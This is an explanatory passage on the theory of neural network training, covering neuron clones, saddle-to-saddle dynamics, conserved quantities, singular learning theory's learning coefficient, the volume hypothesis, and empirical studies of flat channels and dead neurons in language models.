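Tanh networks need not train this way. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so when weights are small, the incoming weights of all neurons become nearly proportional and their matrix approaches rank one. But tanh(x) and tanh(2x) cannot be merged into one neuron, even though their weights are proportional. The set of rank-one matrices is therefore not invariant under training, and Zhang and colleagues expect that tanh networks generally do not move from saddle to saddle. So a low-rank weight matrix in a tanh network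 does not prove that the network has redundant neurons.

In deep networks, most results concern only the first departure from zero. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long this departure takes with smooth activations when r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at scale 1. The time is of order log(1/ε) for r = 2 and ε^(−(r−2)) for larger r. With ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, this gives about 5 for two small layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four. They also prove that as a network with one output leaves zero, the target's features grow together in fixed proportions, as parts of a single signal, rather than one by one.

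In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) study the direction in which the loss falls fastest when the weights are near zero. In this direction, the weight matrices get closer to rank one in deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the singular values other than the largest contribute at most a share of order 1/√ℓ to the sum of squared singular values. The first layers can have a higher rank, and in one example the first matrix has rank two and the later ones have rank one. However, training need not move away from zero in the fastest direction, and Bantzis and colleagues only conjecture that further saddles of gradually increasing rank follow.

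Proofs that cover all of training exist mainly for linear networks and for two-layer networks on particular data. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, for example, proves that two-layer networks learn the relevant input variables of certain functions in sequence. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), analysing all of training remains an open problem for deeper networks.

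Ziyin and colleagues tracked the distances between neurons in a network trained from very small initial weights to imitate another network. The loss fell quickly at about the times when pairs of neurons separated, and stayed flat in between. This fits the saddle-to-saddle account, but the neurons started at an average distance of order 10⁻⁴ only because all the weights were tiny, not because training had made them alike.

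### When the clones last

Clones are temporary if some neuron can still move in a way that lowers the loss. In the linear example, the weak pattern is tiny but never zero, so it eventually grows. In a ReLU network, early alignment can remove the neurons needed to lower the loss further.

Boursier and Flammarion prove this for a family of datasets with three examples. One member has inputs −0.95, 0 and 0.95 with targets 1, 0.1 and 1. Two neurons can fit it exactly:

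f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.05) + ReLU(0.05 − x).

But a neuron with a positive outgoing weight may at first be active only on the left-hand example. D(w) then points along (−0.95, 1), where the first entry is for the incoming weight and the second is for the bias. As the neuron turns in that direction, it also becomes active on the other two examples, and D(w) becomes (0, 0.7). Every other neuron with a positive outgoing weight also turns towards (0, 0.7), unless it is dead.

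As these neurons grow, their combined output settles at 0.7 on all three examples, which is 0.3 too low at the sides and 0.6 too high in the middle. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight that pointed to one side could reduce the error, but none is left. Neurons with negative outgoing weights cannot help, because any that lowered the middle output would add at least as much error at the sides as it removed in the middle. The near-clones therefore persist however long training lasts. This happens at any network width if the initial weights are below a certain scale.

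The amount of training data also affects how alike the neurons become. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, trained networks with 10,000 neurons on noisy examples of a linear function with five inputs. With 500 examples, the networks fitted the noise, and 31% of the neurons were closely aligned with the best linear fit or its opposite. With 5,000 examples, 91% were, and the networks did not fit most of the noise, although they had enough neurons to do so. The change came at around 3,000 examples.

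With more examples, D(w) comes closer to its average over all possible data, which singles out only two directions for this task. Small datasets can produce far more directions. If the n inputs are all perpendicular to one another, the number of possible directions is of order 2ⁿ, so wide networks can keep many distinct groups of neurons. The proof that the alignment lasts requires on the order of d³ log d examples for d-dimensional inputs, and an artificial input distribution. The experiments did not use that distribution, and further runs with GELU or the Adam optimiser gave similar results.

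### Cases where gradient flow does not minimise rank

Small initial weights do not always lead to the lowest possible rank. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) proves this for a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two outputs that learns from two examples. The input vectors have length 1 and meet at an angle between 90° and 180°, and the target vectors have length 1 and are not parallel. The network can fit both examples perfectly with an incoming weight matrix of rank one, but if gradient flow from small weights reaches a perfect fit, the matrix has rank two.

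A rank-one fit needs two neurons that point in exactly opposite directions, each active on one example. But once a neuron is active on only one example, gradient flow can move its incoming weights only along that example's input. When the initial weights are small, the neurons end up pointing roughly along the two inputs, which are less than 180° apart. Timor and colleagues also show that, with positive probability, the final matrix is not even close to rank one. They ran the experiment 288 times with initial weight vectors of length 0.0001, and none of the 79 runs that reached a negligible loss produced a matrix close to rank one.

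The result contradicts a general tendency towards low-rank weight matrices, but it is consistent with a tendency towards few neurons. The two targets are not parallel, so any perfect fit needs two neurons, and opposite ReLU neurons cannot merge. Alignment and rank minimisation are therefore different effects, although they coincide in linear networks.

Timor and colleagues also find settings that favour low rank. In classification with a logistic loss, the weights of a ReLU network keep growing once it classifies every example correctly. If their direction converges to the best solution of a related margin problem, and the network is much deeper than the data require, its weight matrices are on average close to low rank. Gradient flow may not find that solution.

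### Wide networks that barely move

Very wide networks can fit their data while each weight stays close to its random starting value. Suppose a network f(x) = Σ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼx) has m active neurons and all its weights have size s. If every weight changes by a small amount δ in the most useful direction, the output at x = 1 changes by about 2msδ. To change the output by 1, each weight must therefore change by a fraction of its size of about

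1/(2ms²).

For 10,000 neurons, this fraction is 0.5% with weights of size 0.1 and 50% with weights of size 0.01. With weights of size 0.001, the formula gives 50 times the initial size, so the weights must grow far beyond their starting values and the estimate, which assumes small changes, no longer applies.

Researchers call training with very small relative weight changes *lazy*. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes the network in this case as behaving like a kernel method, a model that combines fixed features of the input. The features that the hidden neurons compute hardly change. For neurons with many inputs, random weight vectors of equal length are typically about 1.4 times that length apart, so changes of 0.5% cannot turn them into clones, and near-clones stay about as rare as under random choice.

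The regime depends on how the initial weights scale with width, not on width alone. If the weights keep the same size as the network gets wider, 1/(2ms²) shrinks towards zero and training becomes lazy. If they shrink as λ/√m, the fraction is 1/(2λ²) at every width. Boursier and Flammarion use this scaling, so their alignment results hold even for infinitely wide networks. Bantzis and colleagues place a *mean-field* regime at the border, where neurons move substantially but training need not pass from saddle to saddle. Saddle-to-saddle training appears at even smaller scales.

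Training can still proceed in stages from large initial weights if those weights are close to a special set. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large, low-rank weights plus a small random disturbance. The loss fell quickly at first, then went through plateaus and drops, as in saddle-to-saddle training. They conjecture that the distance from the initial weights to such sets, rather than scale alone, determines how much a network's features change.

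### What gradient flow preserves from the start

Gradient flow also keeps some functions of the weights constant. In the network f(x) = abx with target slope s, a² and b² both change at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so a² − b² stays fixed. If s = 1, training that starts at (a, b) = (2, 0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49), where a² − b² is still 4. Training that starts at (0.01, 0) ends with weights that differ by only 0.00005. The initial weights therefore have little effect on the trained weights when they are small, but can have a lasting effect when they are large.

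Such *conserved quantities* can keep a network away from special parameters. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, list them for a linear network UVᵀx in which U and V are 2 × 2 matrices. They are the three distinct entries of UᵀU − VᵀV. If u₁ and u₂ are the outgoing weights of the two neurons, and v₁ and v₂ their incoming weights, it follows that

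‖u₁ − u₂‖² − ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

stays constant. If U starts as the identity matrix and V as zero, this quantity is 2. The outgoing weights of the two neurons then always stay at least √2 apart, so the neurons can never become clones. U also keeps full rank, because UᵀU always equals the identity plus VᵀV. The function can still have low rank if V does.

For a ReLU network with one output, the conserved quantity for each neuron is aⱼ² − ‖wⱼ‖², where aⱼ is the outgoing weight and wⱼ is the vector of incoming weights. Two neurons that point in the same direction but have different ratios of outgoing to incoming weight turn at different rates, so they can separate again. If the initial weights are small, the conserved quantities stay tiny as the weights grow, so the ratios become almost equal and the neurons turn together.

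With other activations, the imbalance between adjacent layers may be only approximately conserved. Rawal and DeWeese show that it changes at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is a neuron's input. For tanh this is about −2z³/3, or −0.0007 at z = 0.1, so the imbalance hardly changes while the weights are small.

Finite steps also weaken the influence of the initial weights. In the two-weight network, a gradient step of size η with error e = s − ab multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²e². As the network fits the data, e goes to zero and the remaining imbalance persists. But if noisy targets keep |e| near 1 and η is 0.1, the imbalance falls by about 1% per step and is almost gone after 1,000 steps. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) makes the same distinction for deep networks, where noisy, finite steps can erase initial structure that training close to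 gradient flow may preserve.

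## Why low-loss volume can gather around degenerate parameters

Randomly chosen parameters can also concentrate near a measure-zero set if we keep only those that fit the data. This happens even without gradients, because some good solutions have far more nearly equivalent solutions around them than others.

### Two losses on a square

Suppose two weights x and y are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and we keep only the points with a loss below 0.0001. If the loss is x² + y², these points fill a disk around the origin with an area of about 0.0003. If the loss is x²y², they fill a cross-shaped region along both axes, where |xy| < 0.01. This region has an area of about 0.22, roughly 700 times that of the disk.

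The second loss is for a network that multiplies its input by two weights, x and y, and should learn to output zero. Every point on either axis has zero loss, because the output is zero if either weight is zero. The axes cross at the origin, a symmetric parameter where both weights are zero, and the points below the loss threshold are concentrated around it. The small square in which both weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1 covers 1% of the full square but contains 18% of these points. The share rises to 55% if the loss must be below 10⁻⁸, and to 69% at 10⁻¹². It tends to 100% as the threshold falls to zero, although a single random draw still has probability zero of landing exactly on an axis.

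### The learning coefficient

*Singular learning theory*, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes such concentration for any analytic loss. (In this theory, "singular" describes the loss near its minima, not the surface of functions that a network can compute.) Near a minimum, consider the parameters whose loss exceeds the lowest value by at most ε. As Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, states the law, their volume for small ε is approximately

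c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m − 1).

The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*, and the integer m is its multiplicity. This λ is unrelated to the weight decay coefficient. The lower λ is, the more slowly the volume shrinks as ε falls, and the more *degenerate* the parameter is. If two parameters have the same λ, the one with the larger m is more degenerate.

For the loss x²y², the part of the square where the loss is below ε has area 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), which gives λ = ½ and m = 2 at the origin. The table compares this loss with others.

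| Loss | Lowest λ | m | Area for ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area for ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.00000003 |
| x² | ½ | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| x²y² | ½ | 2 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| x⁴y² | ¼ | 1 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

If the loss grows with the square of the distance from a flat set of codimension k, a loss below ε means a distance below about √ε. The low-loss volume therefore scales as ε^(k/2), so λ = k/2. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats 2λ as an effective number of parameters. Counting the directions in which the loss has no curvature can give the wrong λ. For example, x²y² has no curvature in any direction at the origin, so this count would give λ = 0, but λ is ½.

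The law also shows which special parameters random sampling favours. Suppose a smaller network fits the data exactly, and the larger network has one output and one spare neuron with n inputs and a smooth activation. Setting the spare neuron's outgoing weight to zero imposes one equation, which adds ½ to λ. The spare neuron could instead be a clone of another neuron. Once the pair has the right combined effect, a separation u between the two neurons' incoming weights and biases changes the output only in proportion to u². The separation can therefore be as large as about ε^(1/4) in each of n + 1 directions, which adds (n + 1)/4 to λ.

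With one input, the addition is ½ for both a disconnected neuron and a clone. With ten inputs, it is still ½ for a disconnected neuron but 2.75 for a clone. At ε = 0.0001, ignoring constants, the disconnected neuron then shrinks the volume by a factor of about 100 and the clone by about 10¹¹, so low-loss volume favours disconnected neurons much more than clones in ten-input networks.

### Fit against degeneracy

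Bayesian learning starts from a prior density over parameters and multiplies it by the probability that each parameter gives to the data. If L is the average negative log-probability over n examples, the result, called the posterior, is proportional to the prior times e^(−nL). It gives substantial weight only to parameters whose loss is within about 1/n of the best nearby. The total weight of a region with minimum loss L and learning coefficient λ is therefore about e^(−nL) n^(−λ), ignoring constants and powers of log n. Its negative logarithm is the *free energy*:

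F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. The Bayesian information criterion, an older formula for choosing between models, has half the number of parameters in place of λ.

A more degenerate region can dominate despite a slightly worse fit, but only while data are scarce. Suppose one region has λ = 10 and another has λ = 5 and a loss that is 0.01 higher. With 1,000 examples, the second region's advantage from degeneracy is 5 log 1,000 ≈ 34.5 and its penalty for the worse fit is 10, so it dominates. With 10,000 examples, the advantage is about 46 and the penalty is 100, so the first region dominates. The advantage and penalty are equal at about 4,200 examples.

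The most degenerate parameter often does not fit the data. In most networks the all-zero parameter is extremely degenerate, but the network it gives outputs only zero. Suppose the network with weights x and y must learn a slope of 0.1, and the inputs and noise both have variance 1. The loss at the origin is then 0.005 above the minimum. With 100 examples, this lowers the origin's posterior weight by a factor of only e^0.5. With 10,000 examples the factor is e^50, and the posterior moves to the curve xy = 0.1, which does not cross itself.

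In this account, a region's posterior probability depends on how well it fits the data and on its volume, not on how a search reaches it. An optimiser, by contrast, follows a single path from its starting point, so it may miss the region with the most volume or end in one with very little. If the prior has a density, the posterior does too, and exact special parameters still have probability zero.

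### Random networks that fit

Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis* in 2022, according to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025). It holds that networks generalise because solutions that generalise well fill most of the low-loss volume, and that the optimiser's bias towards particular solutions matters less. To test whether SGD's solutions resemble random ones, researchers have used *Guess and Check*, which draws networks at random until one fits the training data.

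Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared SGD with random networks that made no training errors on two-class tasks. The random networks generalised worse. But the tasks had at most 32 training examples, because finding such networks at random soon takes too much computation. Random guesses would get all 32 examples right about once in four billion attempts. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a simulation method from physics on larger datasets and often found that typical low-loss networks generalised about as well as SGD-trained ones, or better.

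The amount of data may explain the disagreement. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied image classifiers in which every weight is 1 or −1. They used a random walk to estimate how many of the possible networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The table shows results for their basic network, which has 75,958 weights. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training examples.

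| Dataset | Examples | Random | SGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 | 31.7% | 56.3% | 24.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 69.4% | 7.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 75.7% | 8.4 |

The gap usually shrank with more data, and wider and deeper networks showed a similar pattern. SGD still had an advantage in every case.

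Architecture matters too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for networks that multiply several matrices, Guess and Check generalises better as depth increases, but not as width increases. Low-loss volume also depends on the dataset. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) argues that the solutions a network finds with a large dataset generalise well but occupy little volume in the loss landscape of a small one, which would explain why training on the small dataset does not find them.

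These experiments are only indirect evidence about special parameters because they compare test accuracy, and two networks can be equally accurate without being equally degenerate. There are also only finitely many networks with weights of 1 and −1, and each has positive probability, so they have no measure-zero sets in the usual sense.

### Noisy training at low temperature

Training can sample from a distribution like the posterior if it adds the right noise. *Langevin dynamics* adds noise of equal strength in every direction and at every parameter:

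dθ = −∇U dt + √(2T) dB,

where U is the loss plus any penalty, B is Brownian motion, and the temperature T sets the strength of the noise. If the process has an equilibrium, the density of θ there is proportional to e^(−U/T).

Larsson studies the limit of low temperature for training that starts at a perfect fit, with time rescaled so that the noise along the set of perfect fits keeps a fixed strength. For the loss x²y², suppose training starts on the x-axis. The noise keeps pushing y slightly away from zero, and the slope of the loss pushes it back. On average, the same slope also pushes x towards the origin, because the low-loss valley around the axis is wider there. The position then follows approximately

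dx = −(1/x) dt + √2 dB.

This process reaches the crossing and stops there. From x = 1, it arrives by time 1 with probability e^(−1/4), or about 0.78. With the loss x⁴y², a process that starts on the x-axis instead reaches the more degenerate y-axis and keeps moving along it.

For general analytic losses, Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion, which passes from less to more degenerate parts of the set of perfect fits. The paper does not prove that the noisy process converges to this motion, and it excludes non-analytic activations such as ReLU.

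### Noisy training at a fixed temperature

*Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues, 2026) studies equilibrium when the temperature stays fixed. Many networks have no equilibrium without a penalty, because rescaling lets their weights drift to infinity without changing the function. The paper therefore adds weight decay of strength γ, finds the equilibrium, and then lets γ shrink to zero.

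The result depends on the order of the limits. If T goes to zero before γ, the process selects the best fit with the smallest weights, as in the theory of weight decay. If T stays fixed, the result also depends on the volume of parameters that compute each function. These volumes usually become infinite as γ shrinks, but dividing them by a common factor leaves a finite relative volume for each function. The logarithm of this relative volume is the *renormalised entropy*.

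**Diagonal networks** multiply each input by a product of separate weights, such as w = uv. Every non-zero product has the same relative volume in the limit, so symmetry creates no bias. This differs from the example of the square, where the arms of the cross ended at ±1, because the arms now extend without limit and the volume far out along them eventually outweighs the extra volume near the crossing.

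The bias disappears slowly. Portilheiro and colleagues prove that, at a late time t, a diagonal network without decay behaves as if γ were about 1/(2t). By their formula, for T = 0.2 and t = 10,000, the density at a product of 0.01 is still about 1.5 times the density at a product of 1 with the same loss.

Linear networks have a lasting bias towards low rank. For a 2 × 2 matrix W = UVᵀ, the relative volume is the average of 1/‖Wq‖ over all unit vectors q, so it is larger for matrices that strongly shrink some directions. The relative volume is 1 when both singular values are 1, 2.35 when one of them falls to 0.1, and 3.81 when it falls to 0.01. It grows without bound as W approaches reduced rank, but so slowly that a matrix of exactly reduced rank still has probability zero.

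Portilheiro and colleagues simulated 2,048 linear networks that learned the 4 × 4 identity matrix without decay. The smallest singular values of the learned matrices moved closer to zero than expected from the loss alone, which is consistent with the entropy. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the result for late training in diagonal networks extends to linear networks.

**ReLU networks** have a more drastic bias. When γ is tiny, the equilibrium contains networks with enormous weights, most of which produce enormous outputs and so have a very high loss. But a network with a wholly inactive layer outputs zero however large its weights are. Portilheiro and colleagues prove that the probability of the zero function tends to 1 as γ shrinks, even if that function fits the data badly. The proof assumes that networks with an inactive layer fill positive volume, and that the loss grows without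 limit as any non-zero function is scaled up.

They call this outcome *neural heat death*. In 512 simulations of a network with three hidden layers, training without decay switched off more and more neurons, and the loss rose. With decay, the share of networks that output zero settled at the predicted level. Inactive ReLU networks fill a positive volume of parameter space, so heat death is not an example of training favouring a measure-zero set.

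There is also a milder bias towards weak neurons. If a neuron contributes little to the output, changing the direction of its incoming weights barely changes the function, so many parameter settings give nearly the same result. For the same reason, points in a disk crowd near the centre when their radius and angle are each chosen uniformly at random.

### Does SGD behave like Bayesian sampling?

Real gradient noise differs from Langevin noise in ways that affect all these results. It is stronger in some directions than in others and, unlike Langevin noise, cannot push training off an invariant set. SGD also generally lacks an equilibrium distribution of the form e^(−U/T), and its weights can keep circulating in a preferred direction even after their distribution settles. Portilheiro and colleagues add that SGD tends to balance the weights of adjacent layers, while Langevin dynamics spreads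 out over all the weights that compute the same function.

Supporters of singular learning theory recognised this gap early. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Wei, Murfet and colleagues, 2020) lists the relationship between SGD and the posterior among the important open problems. There is some evidence of a relationship. Scherlis and Belrose cite work by Mingard and colleagues (2021) in which SGD behaved approximately like a Bayesian sampler whose prior was the distribution of randomly initialised networks. But *My impression of singular learning theory* argues that SGD may well favour broad basins without being drawn to the special points where several of them meet. Larsson's motion towards the crossing is one possible mechanism for this attraction, though only for Langevin noise.

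SGD ends up where the posterior concentrates in some simple models but not in others. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* gives examples with one or two weights. In one, a line of perfect fits contained a more degenerate point, and SGD moved along the line to that point, where the posterior also concentrates. In another, the loss was flatter on both sides of the line, and SGD stopped at scattered places along it, while the posterior still concentrated at the most degenerate point.

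SGD behaves differently on the two networks because noise affects their gradients differently. Suppose the correct outputs are random numbers around zero. If the network multiplies its input by xy, a noisy example moves a point on the x-axis slightly off it. Many such steps shrink the difference between x² and y² until training nears the point where the axes cross. If the network multiplies its input by x²y², the gradient of every example is zero on both axes, so SGD stops wherever it reaches one. Degeneracy can therefore stop SGD before it reaches the most degenerate point.

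In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to correct for such differences. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which SGD can't easily reach some regions. They derive that if SGD settles into a steady distribution within a region, that distribution is a *tempered* posterior, with probabilities raised to a power that depends on the learning coefficient. On a small artificial dataset, SGD favoured one cluster of solutions more than the approximate posterior did, but the two distributions almost matched after the correction. However, they chose a length scale in the correction by checking how well theory and experiment agreed, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

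### Does degeneracy explain generalisation?

A second objection is that the theory might not explain generalisation even if SGD did sample from the posterior. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse describes a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree up to four. One can arrange its parameters so that an implausible polynomial has a lower learning coefficient than a more natural one that fits the same data. The posterior then gives more weight to the implausible polynomial. Skalse concludes that a low learning coefficient does not by itself mean good generalisation, which also depends on how the architecture maps parameters to functions.

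Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, replied that he thought it came close to explaining how models with too many parameters can generalise at all. But he agreed that it does not explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data, and that some introductions to the theory had given readers the wrong impression. Liam Carroll, who wrote one of those introductions, called the polynomial example pathological and expected low learning coefficients to go with simple functions in practice. Skalse expected this too, but maintained that the theory does not prove it.

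### Exact singularities and finite data

In the same discussion, Dmitry Vaintrob suggested that real datasets are large enough to reveal approximate singularities. He later became more critical, pointing out in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that having a singularity is itself a measure-zero property of a loss function, since a small change in the data or architecture usually removes it. For example, changing x²y² to (xy − 0.001)² replaces the two crossing lines of minima with two smooth curves.

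Such a change may have little effect at realistic precision. The area with a loss below 0.0001 is about 0.224 in both cases. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define a learning coefficient for each loss scale ε, instead of taking the limit as ε goes to zero. Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴. With c = 0.1, the coefficient is about 0.26 at ε = 0.01, close to the value of ¼ for a purely quartic loss. At ε = 10⁻⁶ it is about 0.50, as for an ordinary quadratic minimum. A nearly degenerate parameter can behave like a degenerate one until there is enough data to tell them apart. Choosing the right scale remains an open problem.

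This remedy works best when small and large effects are clearly separate, and Vaintrob doubts that they are in real networks. The singular values of trained weight matrices often fall off gradually, roughly as a power law, so there is no gap between the values one could treat as zero and the rest. He argues that replacing the small values with zeros gives wrong predictions for the free energy.

His main example, in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, is a network that does have an exact singularity. It has one input, 128 tanh neurons without biases, and 256 weights, and its task is to output zero. Setting all 128 outgoing weights to zero gives λ = 64. But the network's possible outputs differ mainly in a few broad patterns, and the finer patterns are so faint that detecting them would take a huge dataset. In his experiment, the measured coefficient started far below 64 and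 grew roughly with the square of log n. It would reach 64 only with an astronomical number of examples.

However, 64 is too high for the limit. It is correct at a typical parameter whose outgoing weights are all zero, but the incoming weights can also be close to zero. The power series of tanh contains only odd powers, so the output depends on the sums Σ aᵢbᵢ, Σ aᵢbᵢ³, Σ aᵢbᵢ⁵ and so on, where aᵢ is an outgoing and bᵢ an incoming weight. If the incoming weights are all below ε^(1/46) in size, the sums from the 23rd power onwards are at most of order √ε, so only the first 11 have to cancel. The parameters that meet both conditions have a volume of order ε^5.65, so the network's lowest learning coefficient is at most 5.65.

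If the measured coefficient keeps growing with the square of log n, it will reach 5.65 when log n is about 30% of the value needed to reach 64. If reaching 64 took 10⁸⁰ examples, for instance, reaching 5.65 would take about 10²⁴. The correction makes the singularity far more important than it would be under Vaintrob's figure, but he may still be right that the limit can lie beyond any real dataset.

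Vaintrob accepts that free energy governs generalisation in Bayesian learning, that networks which generalise well tend to have more low-loss volume around them, and that measured learning coefficients are informative at a finite scale. He objects only to reading those measurements as evidence of exact singularities.

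## What has been found in trained networks

Small networks show most clearly where training ends, because researchers can follow gradient flow almost to convergence and inspect every weight. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues trained thousands of small networks from ordinary random starting weights in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025). Some runs ended with neurons that were exact clones of each other. In others, two neurons kept moving closer together but never became redundant.

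### Exact clones in small networks

The clones appeared in networks with two inputs, one output, up to five hidden neurons and no biases, trained to fit a curved test function. Between 10% and 30% of the runs converged to a network in which two neurons had the same incoming weights. Many of these networks reached the same loss as a narrower network. This is expected on the attracting part of Fukumizu and Amari's line, where the wide network computes the narrow network's best fit. The study did not calculate how often losses would match by chance, but such matches would be extremely unlikely without clones.

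Adding biases removed almost all the clones. A bias gives the two copies one more way to separate and lower the loss. Attracting lines are rarer still when the network has several outputs, so this kind of clone probably occurs only in very small models.

### Flat channels

In a flat channel, the incoming weights of two neurons converge while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. Suppose the incoming weights are w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1, and the outgoing weights are c/2 + a/(2ε) and c/2 − a/(2ε). As ε shrinks, the pair's output approaches

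c σ(w · x) + a (Δ · x) σ′(w · x).

The second term multiplies a linear function of the input by the slope of the activation function, a product that a single neuron generally cannot compute. Engineers build the same kind of product into some networks and call it a gated linear unit.

The table shows an example with two tanh neurons, one input, w = 1, c = 0 and a = 1.

| ε | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output at x = 1 |
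|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 5 and −5 | 0.4210 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 and 0.99 | 50 and −50 | 0.4200 |
| Limit | 1 and 1 | Infinite | 0.4200 |

The incoming weights approach the measure-zero set where they are equal, but the function does not approach that of a smaller network. Proximate rank is misleading here. Within a radius of 0.01, both incoming weights in the second row can be set to 1, which makes the outgoing weights cancel. The proximate rank is therefore 0, although the pair outputs 0.42 at x = 1. Networks with similar weights are guaranteed to compute similar functions only if the outgoing weights are not too large.

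Martinelli and colleagues looked for channels in 4,420 networks with biases. Most had one hidden layer of 2 to 16 neurons and between 2 and 16 inputs. The targets were a fixed test function and random functions of four degrees of roughness. A run counted as a channel if it met three conditions:

- The norm of the weights exceeded 1,000.
- The incoming weight vectors of two neurons were less than about 2.6° apart.
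- More than 90% of the late weight updates lay along the channel.

For every target, training had a substantial probability of entering a channel, and this probability was higher for rougher targets. In networks with three hidden layers, channels appeared in all three layers.

The study gives no chance rate for such close pairs, but it can be estimated. If the incoming vectors pointed in random directions, a network with 16 neurons and two inputs would contain about 0.06 pairs less than 2.6° apart on average. With 16 inputs, the number falls to about 3 × 10⁻²¹. Chance could produce an occasional close pair in the networks with the fewest inputs, but not one that also has huge outgoing weights of opposite sign.

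A channel looks like an ordinary minimum because the loss falls very slowly along it. Near the end of a channel, the loss exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to ε². The difference D between the outgoing weights is a/ε, so the slope of the loss along the channel shrinks as 1/D³. Raising D from 10 to 100 makes the slope a thousand times smaller. Even accurate solvers for gradient flow never raised 1/ε above a few hundred without a special procedure for jumping ahead.

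SGD and Adam stop earlier. The channel gets flatter along its length, but the curvature across it grows as 1/ε², and eventually the steps overshoot. The smallest ε that training can reach is roughly proportional to the square root of the step size, so steps 100 times smaller bring the neurons only ten times closer. Weight decay also halts progress, because it penalises large outgoing weights. The network then appears to be at a flat minimum with finite weights, and in these experiments its loss was similar to that of ordinary minima.

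Martinelli and colleagues expected channels to occur in transformers and large convolutional networks too, but had not yet measured how often they do. The clusters of near-identical neurons in VGG-16 and ResNet-18 do not match channels well, because their neurons also had similar outgoing weights.

### Students that copy a smaller network

Clones are easier to find when a large student network learns to imitate a smaller teacher. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) identifies which neurons a student can contain if it copies the teacher perfectly or almost perfectly.

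| Type | Weights | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Incoming weights of a teacher neuron, with outgoing weights that add up to the teacher's | Replace one teacher neuron |
| Cancelling group | Equal incoming weights, with outgoing weights that add up to zero | None |
| Constant | Zero incoming weights | Adds a constant |
| Linear group | Equal or opposite incoming weights, with outgoing weights that add up to zero | Adds a linear function |
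| Out of range | Switching point beyond the data | Constant or linear on the data |

Linear groups exist for activations such as ReLU and softplus, since, for example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Out-of-range neurons occur in student networks that are nearly but not exactly perfect. Like dead neurons, they occupy a region of parameter space that has nonzero volume. All the other types require the parameters to satisfy equations, so they have measure zero.

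A student network that matches its teacher perfectly and has spare neurons must therefore have special parameters, whatever method finds them. Every such network contains duplicate neurons or some other redundancy, so finding duplicates does not show that gradient descent favours them over other perfect fits.

Sareen and colleagues trained a student network with ten neurons to copy a teacher with two, using L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss. At zero loss, eight of the student's neurons had formed two groups, one for each teacher neuron. The outgoing weights within each group added up to 10 and 8 respectively, matching the teacher's weights. The remaining two neurons cancelled each other out.

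In a student with three neurons, two of them split one teacher neuron's outgoing weight of 10 into 6.62 and 3.38. That student is reducible but not symmetric, because swapping the two neurons changes the parameter. Sareen and colleagues chose an activation function for which all perfect fits have this structure. They describe their analysis as an existence result, which characterises the available minima but does not prove which ones gradient descent reaches.

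Larger students approach zero loss without reaching it, so their neurons match the teacher's only approximately. Martinelli and colleagues therefore trained several students on the same teacher and grouped neurons with similar incoming weights across all of them. Copies of teacher neurons recurred across students, while the incoming weights of superfluous neurons varied between students. This recurrence is a useful control, although the study did not compare the students with random networks. The method recovered the teacher's weights with fewer than 10% extra neurons per layer.

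The spare neurons still helped training. Students without them got stuck at minima with high loss, whereas students four times as wide as the teacher reliably reached a loss close to zero.

### Inactive neurons in language models

Language models have no known small teacher, so researchers have mostly counted dead neurons, which never activate. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examined OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead when tested on a large and varied collection of text. Dead neurons were more common in larger models.

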